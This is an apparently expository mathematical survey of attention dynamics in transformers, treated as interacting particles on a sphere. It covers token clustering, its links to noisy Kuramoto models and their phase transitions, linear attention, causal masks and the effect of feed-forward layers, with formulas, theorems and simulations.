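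Their proof is weaker than the simulation, because it shows only that a smooth solution of the reversed heat equation nearly satisfies the attention equation, not that the tokens follow that solution. The reversed equation is extremely unstable, so small errors can grow quickly. If $V = -I$, so that the tokens repel each other, the ordinary heat equation applies instead.

### Beyond identity matrices

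With other matrices, tokens can move substantially before any of this begins. Bruno and colleagues proved that for large β and any invertible $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the tokens at first move almost independently. Within a time that does not depend on β, they approach a subspace determined by the product $VK^\top Q$. Sharpening then takes a time of order β and merging takes an exponentially long time, but the results for these two stages require the matrices to act like multiples of the identity on that subspace. It is also unproved that each stage leads to the next.

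*Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* puts a rate on the first stage when $VK^\top Q$ is symmetric. The theorem compares the density at time $t$ with the starting density projected onto the eigenvectors of this product that have the largest eigenvalue. The distance between the two is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(\beta+1)}{\beta}}\;e^{Ct} + e^{-ct},$$

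with positive constants $c$ and $C$. This is small only while $t$ is at most of order $\log\beta$, so the guaranteed lifetime is much shorter than that of separated clusters. If all the matrices are the identity, the projection changes nothing, and the theorem says only that the density stays close to where it started. That agrees with the reversed heat equation, which needs a time of order β to change the density noticeably.

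Simulations suggest that the tokens later leave the projected arrangement. In one example with 2,000 tokens at β = 30, they first gathered on a great circle and then moved to two opposite points, given by the eigenvector of $V$ with the largest eigenvalue. Convergence to such a final state is a conjecture.

Information about word order can also change the final state. In *Anti Mode-Collapse in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables*, Imaizumi, Koyama and colleagues (2026) multiplied the USA interaction between two tokens by a factor that depends on their positions in the text. If the factor is never negative, well-separated groups again tighten quickly and then stay apart for a long time, and consensus still has the highest energy.

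They also studied a rule based on rotary position embeddings, which rotate each token by an angle proportional to its position. In rotated coordinates this rule is exactly the USA dynamics, so the tokens reach consensus there. In the original coordinates each token is rotated by a different angle, so the tokens stay spread along a circle forever. In simulations with β = 1 and up to 256 tokens, the tokens had collapsed to a point by time 20 under plain USA but not under the rotary rule. The exact equality with USA does not apply to working models, because their rotary embeddings rotate only the queries and keys, while this rule also rotates the values.

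## Noisy oscillators and noisy attention

Random noise can help or hinder consensus, depending on whether all tokens share it or each gets its own. Independent noise spreads the tokens out. With β = 0 on a circle, the system is then the noisy Kuramoto model, which has a synchronisation threshold. For β > 0, attention has a modified version of this threshold. Shared noise, which random layer weights produce, can merge the tokens even without attention.

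### Alignment against diffusion

Take identical Kuramoto oscillators and add an independent random walk to each phase:

$$d\theta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa}}\;dB_i.$$

Here $B_i$ is a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose displacement over time $t$ has variance $t$. The parameter $\kappa$ measures the strength of the alignment relative to the noise.

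As before, the sum collapses to $r\sin(\psi-\theta_i)$. The alignment gathers the oscillators around $\psi$ and the noise scatters them. For very many oscillators, the two balance when the density of phases is proportional to $e^{\kappa r\cos(\theta-\psi)}$. This density must itself have order parameter $r$, which requires

$$r = \frac{I_1(\kappa r)}{I_0(\kappa r)},$$

where $I_0$ and $I_1$ are modified Bessel functions. The value $r = 0$, meaning complete disorder, is always a solution. Since $I_1(x)/I_0(x)$ is less than $x/2$ for every $x > 0$, there is no other solution if $\kappa \le 2$. Above 2, there is exactly one ordered state, up to rotation. Its order parameter is 0.30 at $\kappa = 2.1$, 0.72 at $\kappa = 3$ and 0.83 at $\kappa = 4$.

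Just above the threshold, $r$ grows like $\sqrt{\kappa-2}$, the same square-root law as when unequal frequencies cause the threshold. But $r$ stays below 1 however weak the noise, so the oscillators never reach consensus.

### Noisy attention

The corresponding model of attention, as Rigollet states it, adds independent noise to the USA dynamics:

$$dx_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j\Big)dt + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa}}\;dW_i,$$

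where the $W_i$ are independent Brownian motions on the sphere. At β = 0 and $d = 2$ this is the noisy Kuramoto model, and as $\kappa\to\infty$ the noise disappears. In the mean-field limit, the dynamics lower a free energy,

$$\frac1\kappa\int \mu\log\mu \;-\; E_\beta(\mu).$$

The first term is smallest when the tokens are spread evenly, and the second rewards clustering. The noise determines which one dominates.

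The uniform density is a steady state for every β and $\kappa$. To see when it is stable on a circle, we can add the noise to the earlier calculation for small waves. Attention makes a wave with $k$ peaks grow at the rate $k^2I_k(\beta)/\beta$, and noise damps it at the rate $k^2/\kappa$. The wave therefore grows only if

$$\kappa > \frac{\beta}{I_k(\beta)}.$$

Because $I_k(\beta)$ decreases with $k$, the single-peak wave becomes unstable first as the noise weakens. Without noise, the fastest-growing wave has about $\sqrt{2\beta}$ peaks.

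Under USA the threshold falls quickly as β grows, mostly because the pull between close tokens grows like $e^\beta$. With softmax weights, the same calculation gives the threshold $\beta I_0(\beta)/I_1(\beta)$, which rises instead:

| β | Threshold for κ, USA | Threshold for κ, softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 4.63 |
| 9 | 0.0087 | 9.55 |

So when the weights sum to 1, the sharper the attention, the weaker the noise must be for tokens to start clustering from a uniform spread. The theorems below concern USA.

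### A gradual or a sudden transition

In the Kuramoto case, order appears gradually. Balasubramanian, Banerjee and Rigollet (2025), in *On the Structure of Stationary Solutions to McKean-Vlasov Equations*, proved that for attention on a circle this remains true up to

$$\beta_0 \approx 2.447,$$

the value at which $I_2(\beta) = I_1(\beta)/2$. For larger β the transition is sudden. The state with the lowest free energy jumps from uniform to clustered, and it does so at a smaller $\kappa$ than the one at which the uniform density becomes unstable.

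The reason lies in the shape of the first cluster. Write its density, relative to the uniform one, as $1 + 2p_1\cos\theta + 2p_2\cos2\theta$. The second wave has a positive amplitude $p_2$, which makes the peak sharper than a cosine. For small amplitudes, the steady state must satisfy

$$1-\frac{\kappa I_1(\beta)}{\beta} = \frac{\kappa}{\beta}\,\big(2I_2(\beta)-I_1(\beta)\big)\,p_2.$$

If $2I_2 < I_1$, the right side is negative, so the cluster exists only above the threshold. If $2I_2 > I_1$, the cluster already exists below it, because the sharper peak strengthens the attraction enough to keep the tokens together under noise that would prevent them from gathering in the first place.

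At β = 9, for example, the uniform density is stable against small disturbances up to $\kappa = 0.0087$. But at $\kappa = 0.0073$, a single cluster with a standard deviation of 11 degrees and an order parameter of 0.98 has a lower free energy than the uniform density. Between these values, whether the tokens cluster can depend on where they start.

Further steady states with $k$ evenly spaced peaks branch off at $\beta/I_k(\beta)$ for $k = 2, 3, \dots$. For large $\beta$, these thresholds lie close together relative to their size. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that such multi-peaked states, and mixtures of them, could be metastable, but prove nothing about their lifetimes.

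### Noise on higher-dimensional spheres

Shalova and Schlichting (2024), in *Solutions of stationary McKean-Vlasov equation on a high-dimensional sphere*, found the points in every dimension at which new steady states branch off from the uniform density:

$$\kappa_k = \frac{\beta^{d/2}}{2^{(d-2)/2}\,\Gamma(d/2)\,I_{k+(d-2)/2}(\beta)}, \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots$$

For $d = 2$ this is $\beta/I_k(\beta)$ again. As β tends to 0, the first threshold becomes $\kappa = d$, the analogue of Kuramoto's 2. In high dimensions the threshold depends only weakly on β. For $d = 512$ it falls only from 512 at β = 0 to 473 at β = 9. A token has 511 independent directions to move in, so at $\kappa = 512$ the noise alone typically moves it about 1.1 from its starting point in one unit of time, more than its own length.

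Shalova and Schlichting also proved that the uniform density is the only steady state if

$$\kappa < \frac{d-2}{4\max(\beta e^\beta,\, e^\beta)}.$$

Every starting density then ends up uniform, and the tokens lose all information about the input. At $d = 512$ and β = 1, the bound is 47 and the first threshold is about 511, and the theorem does not exclude other steady states between these two values.

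Their paper also leaves open whether the transition is gradual or sudden for $d \ge 3$. Their test for a sudden transition requires the cube of the dominant wave to have a nonzero average. For attention, the dominant wave is positive on one half of the sphere and equally negative on the other, so its cube averages to zero and the test is inconclusive.

Rigollet considers noisy attention largely unexplored compared with the noisy Kuramoto model, for which mathematicians have shown that the density accurately describes a finite population for all time. Metastable states may prevent a similar result for attention.

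### What the noise stands for

Attention is deterministic once the weights are fixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues use noise as a simple substitute for the feed-forward networks between attention steps, and suggest that a little noise could be useful because it prevents total collapse.

Peletier and Shalova (2025), in *Nonlinear diffusion limit of non-local interactions on a sphere*, proved that repulsion between particles acts like diffusion as its range shrinks to zero, even without noise. Unlike ordinary diffusion, it spreads dense regions faster than sparse ones. They propose that attention heads that push similar tokens apart could have this effect.

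The weak point of the noisy model is its assumption that the noise is independent for each token. A feed-forward network applies the same weights to every token, so two identical tokens receive identical updates and stay identical, whereas independent noise would separate them. Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues (2026) therefore do not expect the architecture to produce independent noise. In *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models*, they derived the noise that random weights do produce.

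### Shared noise that merges tokens

In their model, each layer has a new feed-forward network with random Gaussian weights, but all layers share the same attention matrices. For a network of $L$ layers representing a total time $T$, they multiply the attention output by $T/L$ and the feed-forward output by $\sqrt{T/L}$. The second factor is larger because the random feed-forward outputs partly cancel, so their sum grows only like the square root of the number of layers.

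As a transformer's depth $L$ and the width $m$ of its feed-forward networks grow, the tokens approximately follow a differential equation with two parts, the usual attention velocity and a random velocity field that is the same for all tokens. The mean squared error of this approximation is at most of order $(\log L)/L + 1/m$.

The simplest shared push comes from a bias, a random vector $b$ that the network adds to every token. After normalisation, token $i$ moves by $P_{x_i}b$. Criscitiello and colleagues used the same motion in their proof of consensus. As in their calculation, the cosine $c$ between two tokens increases on average, and if the entries of the bias have variance 1 per unit of time, it does so at the rate

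$$(1-c)(d-2-c),$$

so for $d \ge 3$ a random push that ignores where the tokens are still brings them closer together on average, because of the curvature of the sphere.

The weights of the feed-forward network work against this, since they push tokens at different positions differently. Let $C(c)$ be the covariance of the pushes that two tokens with cosine $c$ receive, in each entry. For two nearby tokens, the average gap $1-c$ changes at the exponential rate

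$$\bar\lambda = (d-1)\,C'(1) - (d-3)\,C(1).$$

The term with $C(1)$ is the effect of the push they share, and the term with $C'(1)$ comes from the difference between their pushes. Agazzi and colleagues proved synchronisation under three conditions:

- $\bar\lambda$ is negative, which is possible only for $d > 3$.
- The random network is not an odd function, so it does not always push opposite tokens in opposite directions.
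- Attention does not increase the missing interaction energy, the distance from its maximum, too fast.

The expected missing energy then decays exponentially from any starting density. With identity matrices, attention never increases the missing energy, so the third condition holds. It also holds if the tokens repel each other weakly, with $V = -\delta I$ for small $\delta$. No such theorem holds for attention alone, because some densities never reach consensus and metastable clusters rule out a uniform rate. The shared noise breaks up these clusters.

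For networks with the common ReLU activation, $\max(0,y)$, the rate is

$$\bar\lambda = \frac1d - \frac{(\sigma_U^2+2\sigma_W^2)(d-3)}{2},$$

where $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_W^2$ are the variances of the biases before and after the activation. Without biases this is positive and the theorem does not apply. But for $d = 512$, a combined variance $\sigma_U^2+2\sigma_W^2$ of less than $10^{-5}$ is enough to make it negative.

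Synchronisation can also occur when the theorem does not apply, because rare runs in which the tokens move apart dominate the average gap. The distance between two nearby tokens in a typical run changes at the rate

$$\lambda_1 = \tfrac12\big[(d-3)\,C'(1)-(d-1)\,C(1)\big],$$

which for ReLU without biases equals $-1/2d$. That is a slow contraction, by a factor of $e$ in about 1,000 units of time for $d = 512$. In a simulation without attention or biases, 64 tokens with $d = 4$ gathered over 2,000 layers. With the odd activation tanh and no biases, the tokens instead end up at two opposite points.

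Shalova (2026), in *Random Quadratic Form with random forcing*, studies a model without attention in which each layer applies a random symmetric matrix plus a random bias of relative size $\gamma$. Without the bias, all tokens end up at two opposite points, but any bias, however small, brings them all to a single point. If $\gamma$ is small, the tokens first approach the opposite pair at a rate of 1/2, and the two clusters then merge at a rate of about $\gamma^2(d-1)/2$. For $d = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the timescales are 2 and about 100.

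In her model, each token considered alone follows ordinary Brownian motion on the sphere, with or without the bias. The tokens' common position therefore keeps moving at random, and synchronisation is visible only when we compare several tokens in the same run. With independent noise, a uniform distribution means that the tokens in one run are spread over the sphere, whereas with shared noise it means that they are together at a point that varies from run to run.

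### Random value matrices and opposite pairs

Randomness inside attention can lead to a different outcome. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the feed-forward networks and gives each layer a new random value matrix with independent, mean-zero entries, while the query and key matrices stay fixed. In the limit of many layers, all tokens again share the same noise, but its effect on each token now depends on the attention weights.

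For two tokens with $Q^\top K = I$, they proved that the tokens either merge or become exactly opposite. Merging always has a positive probability. The opposite pair has a positive probability exactly when

$$\cosh(2\beta) > d-2.$$

The formula for $\lambda_1$ explains this threshold if we apply it to one token and the mirror image of the other. When two tokens are nearly opposite, attention gives token $i$ the output $\tanh(\beta)\,x_i$. At small β the two tokens almost cancel in each other's averages, so they receive hardly any of the push that would keep them in mirror-image positions. At large β each token attends mainly to itself, and the random matrix moves the two in opposite ways. In the formula, $C(1) = \tanh^2\beta$ and $C'(1) = 1$, so the opposite pair attracts nearby tokens if

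$$(d-3) - (d-1)\tanh^2\beta < 0,$$

which is the condition above in another form. The threshold for β is 0.66 for $d = 4$, 1.38 for $d = 10$ and 3.46 for $d = 512$.

In simulations with 40,000 runs per setting and $d$ from 4 to 10, opposite pairs appeared close to the predicted values. With three or more tokens, Fedorov and colleagues also found opposite pairs that lasted until the end of the simulation. They conjecture that these pairs are permanent, but the theorem covers only two tokens. They saw no sign of the long-lived intermediate clusters that occur without noise. For large β, the tokens settled much faster than under the deterministic dynamics.

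They also trained a small image classifier with 128 attention layers and no feed-forward networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures. It was more accurate when each layer started with its own random value matrix than when all layers started with the identity matrix. This supports studying random initialisation, but does not show that opposite pairs caused the improvement.

Training adds a component that is correlated between layers, so the random model describes a network only before training. As a first step beyond the random model, Fedorov and colleagues added a random factor to the USA dynamics. Each layer multiplies the attention output by $1/L + \sigma v/\sqrt L$, where $v$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. With probability 1, two tokens merge if $\sigma^2 < 2e^{-\beta}$ and become opposite if $\sigma^2 > 2e^{-\beta}$.

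The noise favours separation because of the normalisation. A layer with a negative factor pushes the tokens apart and shortens them before normalisation, while a layer with a positive factor pulls them together and lengthens them. The same sideways push turns a shorter vector more, so the separating layers have a greater effect. At β = 4, noise of strength $\sigma = 0.2$ is enough to reverse the outcome.

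## Learned matrices, causal masks and feed-forward layers

Most consensus theorems so far assume identity matrices, which trained transformers do not have. The interaction energy rises over time only if the matrices are compatible, for example if $Q^\top K$ is symmetric and $V$ is a multiple of it. With other matrices, tokens can split into two opposite groups, keep rotating, or oscillate without gathering. With a causal mask, the dynamics also lose this energy, because influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, but consensus becomes easier to prove.

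Below, $S = Q^\top K$ is the score matrix, so token $i$ gives token $j$ the score $x_i\cdot Sx_j$.

### Linear attention is a Kuramoto model

On the circle, the exponential in softmax mixes $\sin x$, $\sin 2x$, $\sin 3x$ and so on, which makes general matrices hard to handle. Linear attention leaves out the exponential and uses the score itself as the weight:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n (x_i\cdot Sx_j)\,Vx_j\Big).$$

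These weights can be negative and do not sum to 1. Engineers use linear attention because its computation grows in proportion to the length of the input, rather than with the square of the length as in softmax attention.

With identity matrices, two tokens on a circle attract each other with strength $\cos x\,\sin x = \tfrac12\sin 2x$, where $x$ is the angle between them. In terms of the doubled angles $\xi_i = 2\theta_i$, the equation becomes

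$$\frac{d\xi_i}{dt} = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \sin(\xi_j-\xi_i),$$

which is exactly the Kuramoto model with identical oscillators and $K = 1$. So the doubled angles synchronise from almost every start. Two tokens have the same doubled angle if they coincide or are exactly opposite, so the tokens end up at one point or at two opposite points.

*On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* extends this to arbitrary $2\times2$ matrices. The reason is easiest to see if we collect all the tokens in one matrix:

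$$M = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n x_jx_j^\top, \qquad \frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}Wx_i \quad\text{with}\quad W = VMS^\top.$$

The entries of $M$ are averages of $\cos^2\theta_j$, $\sin^2\theta_j$ and $\sin\theta_j\cos\theta_j$, which depend only on doubled angles. The velocity of token $i$ also depends only on its own doubled angle:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = a\cos2\theta_i + b\sin2\theta_i + c.$$

The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the same for every token and depend on $S$, $V$ and the average of the vectors $(\cos2\theta_j, \sin2\theta_j)$. This is a Kuramoto model with pure second-harmonic coupling, so the angles enter only through twice their value. We write $r_2$ for the length of that average and $\phi$ for its direction. $r_2$ equals 1 exactly when all the tokens sit at one point or at two opposite points.

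### From many tokens to one equation

Because $W$ is the same for every token, a single matrix $G(t)$ moves all of them:

$$x_i(t) = \mathrm{Norm}\big(G(t)\,x_i(0)\big), \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = WG, \quad G(0) = I.$$

Multiplying $G$ by a positive number changes nothing after normalisation, so on the circle three numbers describe the motion of any number of tokens. Watanabe and Strogatz discovered this kind of reduction in arrays of Josephson junctions, which are superconducting devices that oscillate. In their form, each doubled angle follows

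$$e^{i\xi_k(t)} = \frac{\alpha + e^{i\eta}e^{i\varphi_k}}{1+\bar\alpha\, e^{i\eta}e^{i\varphi_k}},$$

where the angles $\varphi_k$ never change. The complex number $\alpha$ and the real number $\eta$ carry all the movement. If $|\alpha| = 0$, the formula only rotates the tokens. As $|\alpha|$ approaches 1, it sends practically all the doubled angles to the same value.

The reduction does not save any computation by itself, because the equations for $\alpha$ and $\eta$ still contain the average over all $n$ tokens. Ott and Antonsen found a special case in which this average is known. If there are infinitely many tokens and the constants $\varphi_k$ are spread evenly, the doubled angles have the density

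$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\,\frac{1-|\alpha|^2}{|e^{i\xi}-\alpha|^2},$$

a single bump that gets narrower as $|\alpha|$ grows. The average is then $\alpha$ itself, so $r_2 = |\alpha|$, and one equation for a complex number describes the whole population. With identity matrices it reads

$$\frac{dr_2}{dt} = \frac12\,r_2(1-r_2^2),$$

and $r_2$ takes about 11 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 0.999.

### Four choices of matrices

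In this special case, the long-run behaviour depends on the matrices as follows. In the last row, $p$ and $q$ are positive numbers.

| Matrices | Condition | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $V = I$, any $S \ne 0$ | trace of $S$ positive, or determinant of $S$ not positive | two fixed opposite points |
| $S = I$, $V$ symmetric | largest eigenvalue of $V$ not negative | two fixed opposite points |
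| $S$ diagonal, $V$ matched to it | inequalities between the entries | two opposite points that keep moving |
| $S = I$, $V = \begin{pmatrix} p & q\\ -q & -p\end{pmatrix}$ | $p < q$ | no clusters, endless oscillation |

With $V = I$, the order parameter obeys

$$\frac{dr_2}{dt} = \frac{1-r_2^2}{4}\,\big[\operatorname{tr}(S)\,r_2 + s\cos(\phi-\phi_0)\big],$$

where $s \ge 0$ and $\phi_0$ depend on $S$. The velocity of $\phi$ also contains the factor $1-r_2^2$, so all motion stops once the tokens have gathered. If the symmetric part of $S$ is negative definite, they never gather. For $S = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 4\\ -3 & -2\end{pmatrix}$, $r_2$ settles at about 0.19. The average is then constant, and so is the common matrix $W$, but this $W$ keeps rotating the individual tokens.

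For symmetric $V$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2$, the equation for $r_2$ has the same form, with the trace of $V$ in place of the trace of $S$ and $s = \lambda_1-\lambda_2$. The direction $\phi$ turns until the cosine equals 1. The bracket near $r_2 = 1$ is then $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)+(\lambda_1-\lambda_2) = 2\lambda_1$, so the sign of $\lambda_1$ determines whether the tokens gather. The two points lie along the eigenvector of $\lambda_1$.

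For example, $V = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 2 & -4\end{pmatrix}$ has eigenvalues 1.7 and −4.7. Although the negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude, the tokens still gather, at 19° and 199°. If both eigenvalues are negative, the tokens spread out until $M$ is proportional to $V^{-1}$. Then $W = VM$ is a multiple of the identity, so it moves no token sideways.

The third row is easiest to understand with a simpler pair of matrices that behaves the same way, $S = I$ and $V = \begin{pmatrix}p & q\\ -q & p\end{pmatrix}$ with $p > 0$. This $V$ combines a rotation with a stretch by a positive factor. The stretch makes the tokens gather, since $dr_2/dt = \tfrac{p}{2}r_2(1-r_2^2)$, and the rotation keeps turning the two clusters at angular speed $|q|$. An example in which the two matrices do not commute is $S = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$ and $V = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 3\\ -6 & 1\end{pmatrix}$.

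In the last row, the quantity

$$\frac{2p\,r_2\sin\phi + q\,(1+r_2^2)}{(1-r_2^2)^2}$$

stays constant along every path with $r_2 < 1$. If the tokens gathered, the denominator would tend to zero, so the numerator would have to vanish too, which requires $\sin\phi = -q/p$. No angle satisfies this if $p < q$, so the tokens cannot gather, and $r_2$ and $\phi$ run through a closed loop from almost every start. If $p \ge q$, such an angle exists, and the tokens converge to two fixed opposite points.

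The eigenvalues of $V$, $\pm\sqrt{p^2-q^2}$, change from imaginary to real at $p = q$, so a small change in $V$ can turn endless oscillation into clustering. Just below the threshold, the tokens spend most of their time close to one arrangement before they move on, so a short run would look like convergence.

### Beyond the special case

A finite list of tokens never has exactly the form of density that Ott and Antonsen's reduction needs. *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* therefore also proves clustering for starting densities close to that form. The proof covers the first two rows of the table under slightly stricter conditions, namely that the symmetric part of $S$ is positive definite or the largest eigenvalue of $V$ is strictly positive. The theorem still requires the tokens to have a density, so it does not apply directly to a finite list.

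The evidence for higher dimensions comes from simulations with 200 random tokens and $d = 100$, for linear attention and for USA. In the last three rows, $V$ consists of $2\times2$ blocks of the kind described above.

| Matrices | Linear attention | USA |
|---|---|---|
| $V = I$, trace of $S$ positive | two opposite clusters | one cluster |
| $V = I$, symmetric part of $S$ negative definite | no clusters | one cluster |
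| $S = I$, largest eigenvalue of $V$ positive | two opposite clusters | one cluster |
| $S = I$, largest eigenvalue of $V$ negative | tokens stop without clusters | tokens stop without clusters |
| $S = I$, $V$ rotates and stretches | two moving clusters | one moving cluster |
| $S = I$, $p > q$ | two opposite clusters | one cluster |
| $S = I$, $p < q$ | oscillation without clusters | oscillation without clusters |

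Linear attention produces opposite clusters because its weights can change sign. If $S$ and $V$ are both the identity, a token gives negative weight to any token more than 90° away and so moves towards that token's mirror image. USA weights are always positive, so when $V = I$ they produce attraction whatever $S$ is, as in the argument for tokens in one hemisphere. This explains the second row.

Convergence is very slow at the boundaries between regimes. For linear attention with $p = q$, the tokens take about 150,000 time units to cluster, compared with less than 50 in the run with $p > q$.

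The paper leaves open a full reduction for higher dimensions, but the formula with $G(t)$ holds in any dimension. It replaces the tokens with $d^2-1$ numbers, which reduces the number of variables only if there are more than about $d$ tokens. For 200 tokens with $d = 100$, it halves the number of variables.

### Consensus along an eigenvector of V

For softmax attention with general matrices, no such reduction is available, but we can still ask where the tokens can come to rest. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, studied the update layer by layer instead of in continuous time:

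$$x_i \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\Big(x_i + h\,V\sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij}x_j\Big).$$

The analysis assumes that $V$ is symmetric and invertible, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, where $\lambda_1 > 0$, and unit eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$. The query and key matrices are arbitrary.

Once all the tokens coincide at a point $x$, the attention weights no longer matter, and each layer maps $x$ to $\mathrm{Norm}((I+hV)x)$. This is the power method, a standard way to compute eigenvectors. Consensus can therefore rest only at an eigenvector. A small disturbance of all the tokens from $v_k$ towards $v_j$ changes by the factor

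$$\frac{1+h\lambda_j}{|1+h\lambda_k|}$$

per layer, while differences between tokens change by $1/|1+h\lambda_k|$. Both factors are smaller than 1 in size for $k = 1$ if $h$ is small enough, and for every other $k$ the disturbance towards $v_1$ grows. Altafini concludes that consensus at $v_1$ (or $-v_1$) is locally stable and that consensus at every other eigenvector is unstable.

The step size $h$ matters if $V$ has a large negative eigenvalue. When $-\lambda_d > \lambda_1$, the result requires $h < 2/|\lambda_1+\lambda_d|$. With eigenvalues 2, 1 and −5, the limit is 0.67. At $h = 1$, each layer multiplies the three components by 3, 2 and −4, so the component with eigenvalue −5 grows fastest and the tokens flip to the opposite side in every layer. The continuous-time model doesn't show this behaviour because it corresponds to very small steps.

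If attention is uniform (β = 0) and $h$ is small enough, the tokens all reach the same point, either $v_1$ or $-v_1$, from almost every start. With softmax weights, a state with some tokens at $v_1$ and the others at $-v_1$ can also be stable.

Altafini's conditions for this become simple if the two groups are equally large and $S = \beta I$. Each token's attention output is then $\lambda_1\tanh(\beta)$ times the token itself. Moving both groups slightly in the direction of $v_j$ changes the disturbance by

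$$\frac{1+h\lambda_j}{1+h\lambda_1\tanh\beta}$$

per layer. For small steps, the split is stable if $\lambda_2 < \lambda_1\tanh\beta$. With $\lambda_2 = \lambda_1/2$, any β above 0.55 is enough. With $V = I$ the condition always fails, in agreement with the consensus theorems.

Altafini reports that stable splits seem rare in simulations and arise from few starting positions. Their rarity probably depends on how sharp attention is. When β is so large that each token attends almost only to itself, a token moves towards $v_1$ or $-v_1$ depending on which side it started on, so about half of random tokens go each way. The simulation at β = 30 in the section on long-lived clusters also ended at two opposite points.

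For several heads, let $F$ be the sum of the heads' value matrices after the learned output matrix multiplies them. At consensus all the heads have uniform weights, so their outputs add up to $Fx$, and the principal eigenvector of $F$ takes the place of $v_1$.

Altafini ran the simplified dynamics with the learned matrices of ALBERT, which every layer shares, and the tokens converged to consensus along the principal eigenvector of $F$. The test left out the feed-forward network and replaced layer normalisation with dividing each token vector by its length, so it supports the theory only for the attention part of ALBERT.

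### The first token leads

Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so it moves by

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = P_{x_1}Vx_1,$$

whatever the rest of the text contains. If $V = I$, it never moves. The second token then has a fixed target, and each later token follows tokens that have already gathered.

*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proved that tokens under a causal mask converge to a single cluster when $V = I$, for arbitrary query and key matrices. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof from control theory that covers several heads and matrices that change with depth. It shows that the distance of token $i$ from its predecessors eventually depends only on how far apart the predecessors still are, so once tokens $1$ to $i-1$ have gathered, token $i$ joins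 them. If every head has $V = I$, all the tokens converge to the first token's starting position, except from a set of starting positions with zero volume.

A causal mask slows clustering in the earlier example of three tokens at 0°, 40° and 160° with β = 4 and SA weights. If the tokens come in that order, the first stays at 0°. The second comes within one degree of it after about 8 units of time, twice as long as without the mask, because only one of the two moves. The third takes about 900 units, compared with about 190 without the mask. If the token at 160° came first, all three would meet at 160° instead.

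Long-lived clusters also exist under the mask. With $V = I$ and $S = \beta I$, if every earlier token has a cosine of at most $c$ with token $i$, then token $i$ moves at a speed of at most

$$(i-1)\,e^{-\beta(1-c)}.$$

With a causal mask, a token that starts far from all its predecessors hardly moves, and later tokens that start nearby gather around it. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet relate this to a problem of Alfréd Rényi, in which cars of equal length park at random places along a kerb until no gap is large enough for another. On average, the cars fill about 75% of a long kerb. If each car's length is proportional to $1/\sqrt\beta$, the distance over which attention acts, the number of these leading tokens on a circle grows like $\sqrt\beta$, as the number of first clusters does without a mask. They proved only first steps towards this picture.

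If $V$ is symmetric instead of the identity, the first token converges to $v_1$ or $-v_1$, depending on where it starts. Later tokens can join it, but they can also settle at the opposite point, as they can without the mask. For example, with two tokens, β = 1 and a $V$ with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, if the first token is at $v_1$ and the second is near $-v_1$, the second gives itself 88% of its attention. Its distance from $-v_1$ then shrinks at the rate $0.76 - 0.88\times0.5 = 0.32$. Consensus from almost every start, which holds for $V = I$, therefore does not hold for symmetric $V$ in general.

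Real transformers have a different $V$ in every layer. For one head and a symmetric $V$ that changes with depth, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues report that the tokens form a moving cluster that stays within a certain distance of the current principal eigenvector. This distance is larger when the eigenvector turns faster. Like the rotating clusters of linear attention, the cluster never comes to rest, but here it moves because $V$ changes.

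### Feed-forward layers as an outside force

In continuous time, the feed-forward network adds a term to the velocity that depends only on the token's own position:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij}x_j + g(x_i)\Big).$$

Oscillators on the circle whose speed depends on their own phase are called active rotators, and *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* suggests that they could model transformers with feed-forward layers. Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026) study attention with feed-forward layers in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*. Two small examples show that the force from a feed-forward layer can either produce consensus or prevent it.

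In the first example, the network adds the same vector $b$ to every token in every layer. At β = 0, the tokens move so that $\|m+b\|$ increases, where $m$ is the average token. This length is greatest when all the tokens are at $b/\|b\|$, and at every other equilibrium above the minimum, some small movement of the tokens increases it. So the tokens reach consensus from almost every starting position, at a point that does not depend on the input. Without $b$, the consensus point depends on where the tokens started.

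In the second example, the network multiplies each token on the circle by the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}a & 0\\ 0 & -a\end{pmatrix}$ with $a > 0$. This contributes $-a\sin2\theta_i$ to the velocity, which pushes tokens towards 0° or 180°, whichever is nearer. Suppose one tight group sits at each of these points. Under USA, attention makes a small departure from exact opposition grow at the rate $e^{-\beta}$, while the feed-forward force shrinks it at the rate $2a$. The groups therefore stay apart for ever if

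$$a > \tfrac12 e^{-\beta}.$$

At β = 4, $a$ only needs to exceed 0.009, or about 0.0003 under SA with two equal groups. The attraction between distant clusters is so weak that a tiny constant force can make temporary clusters permanent. The consensus theorems for attention alone therefore do not reliably predict the final state of a network with feed-forward layers, although they may still describe how clusters form.

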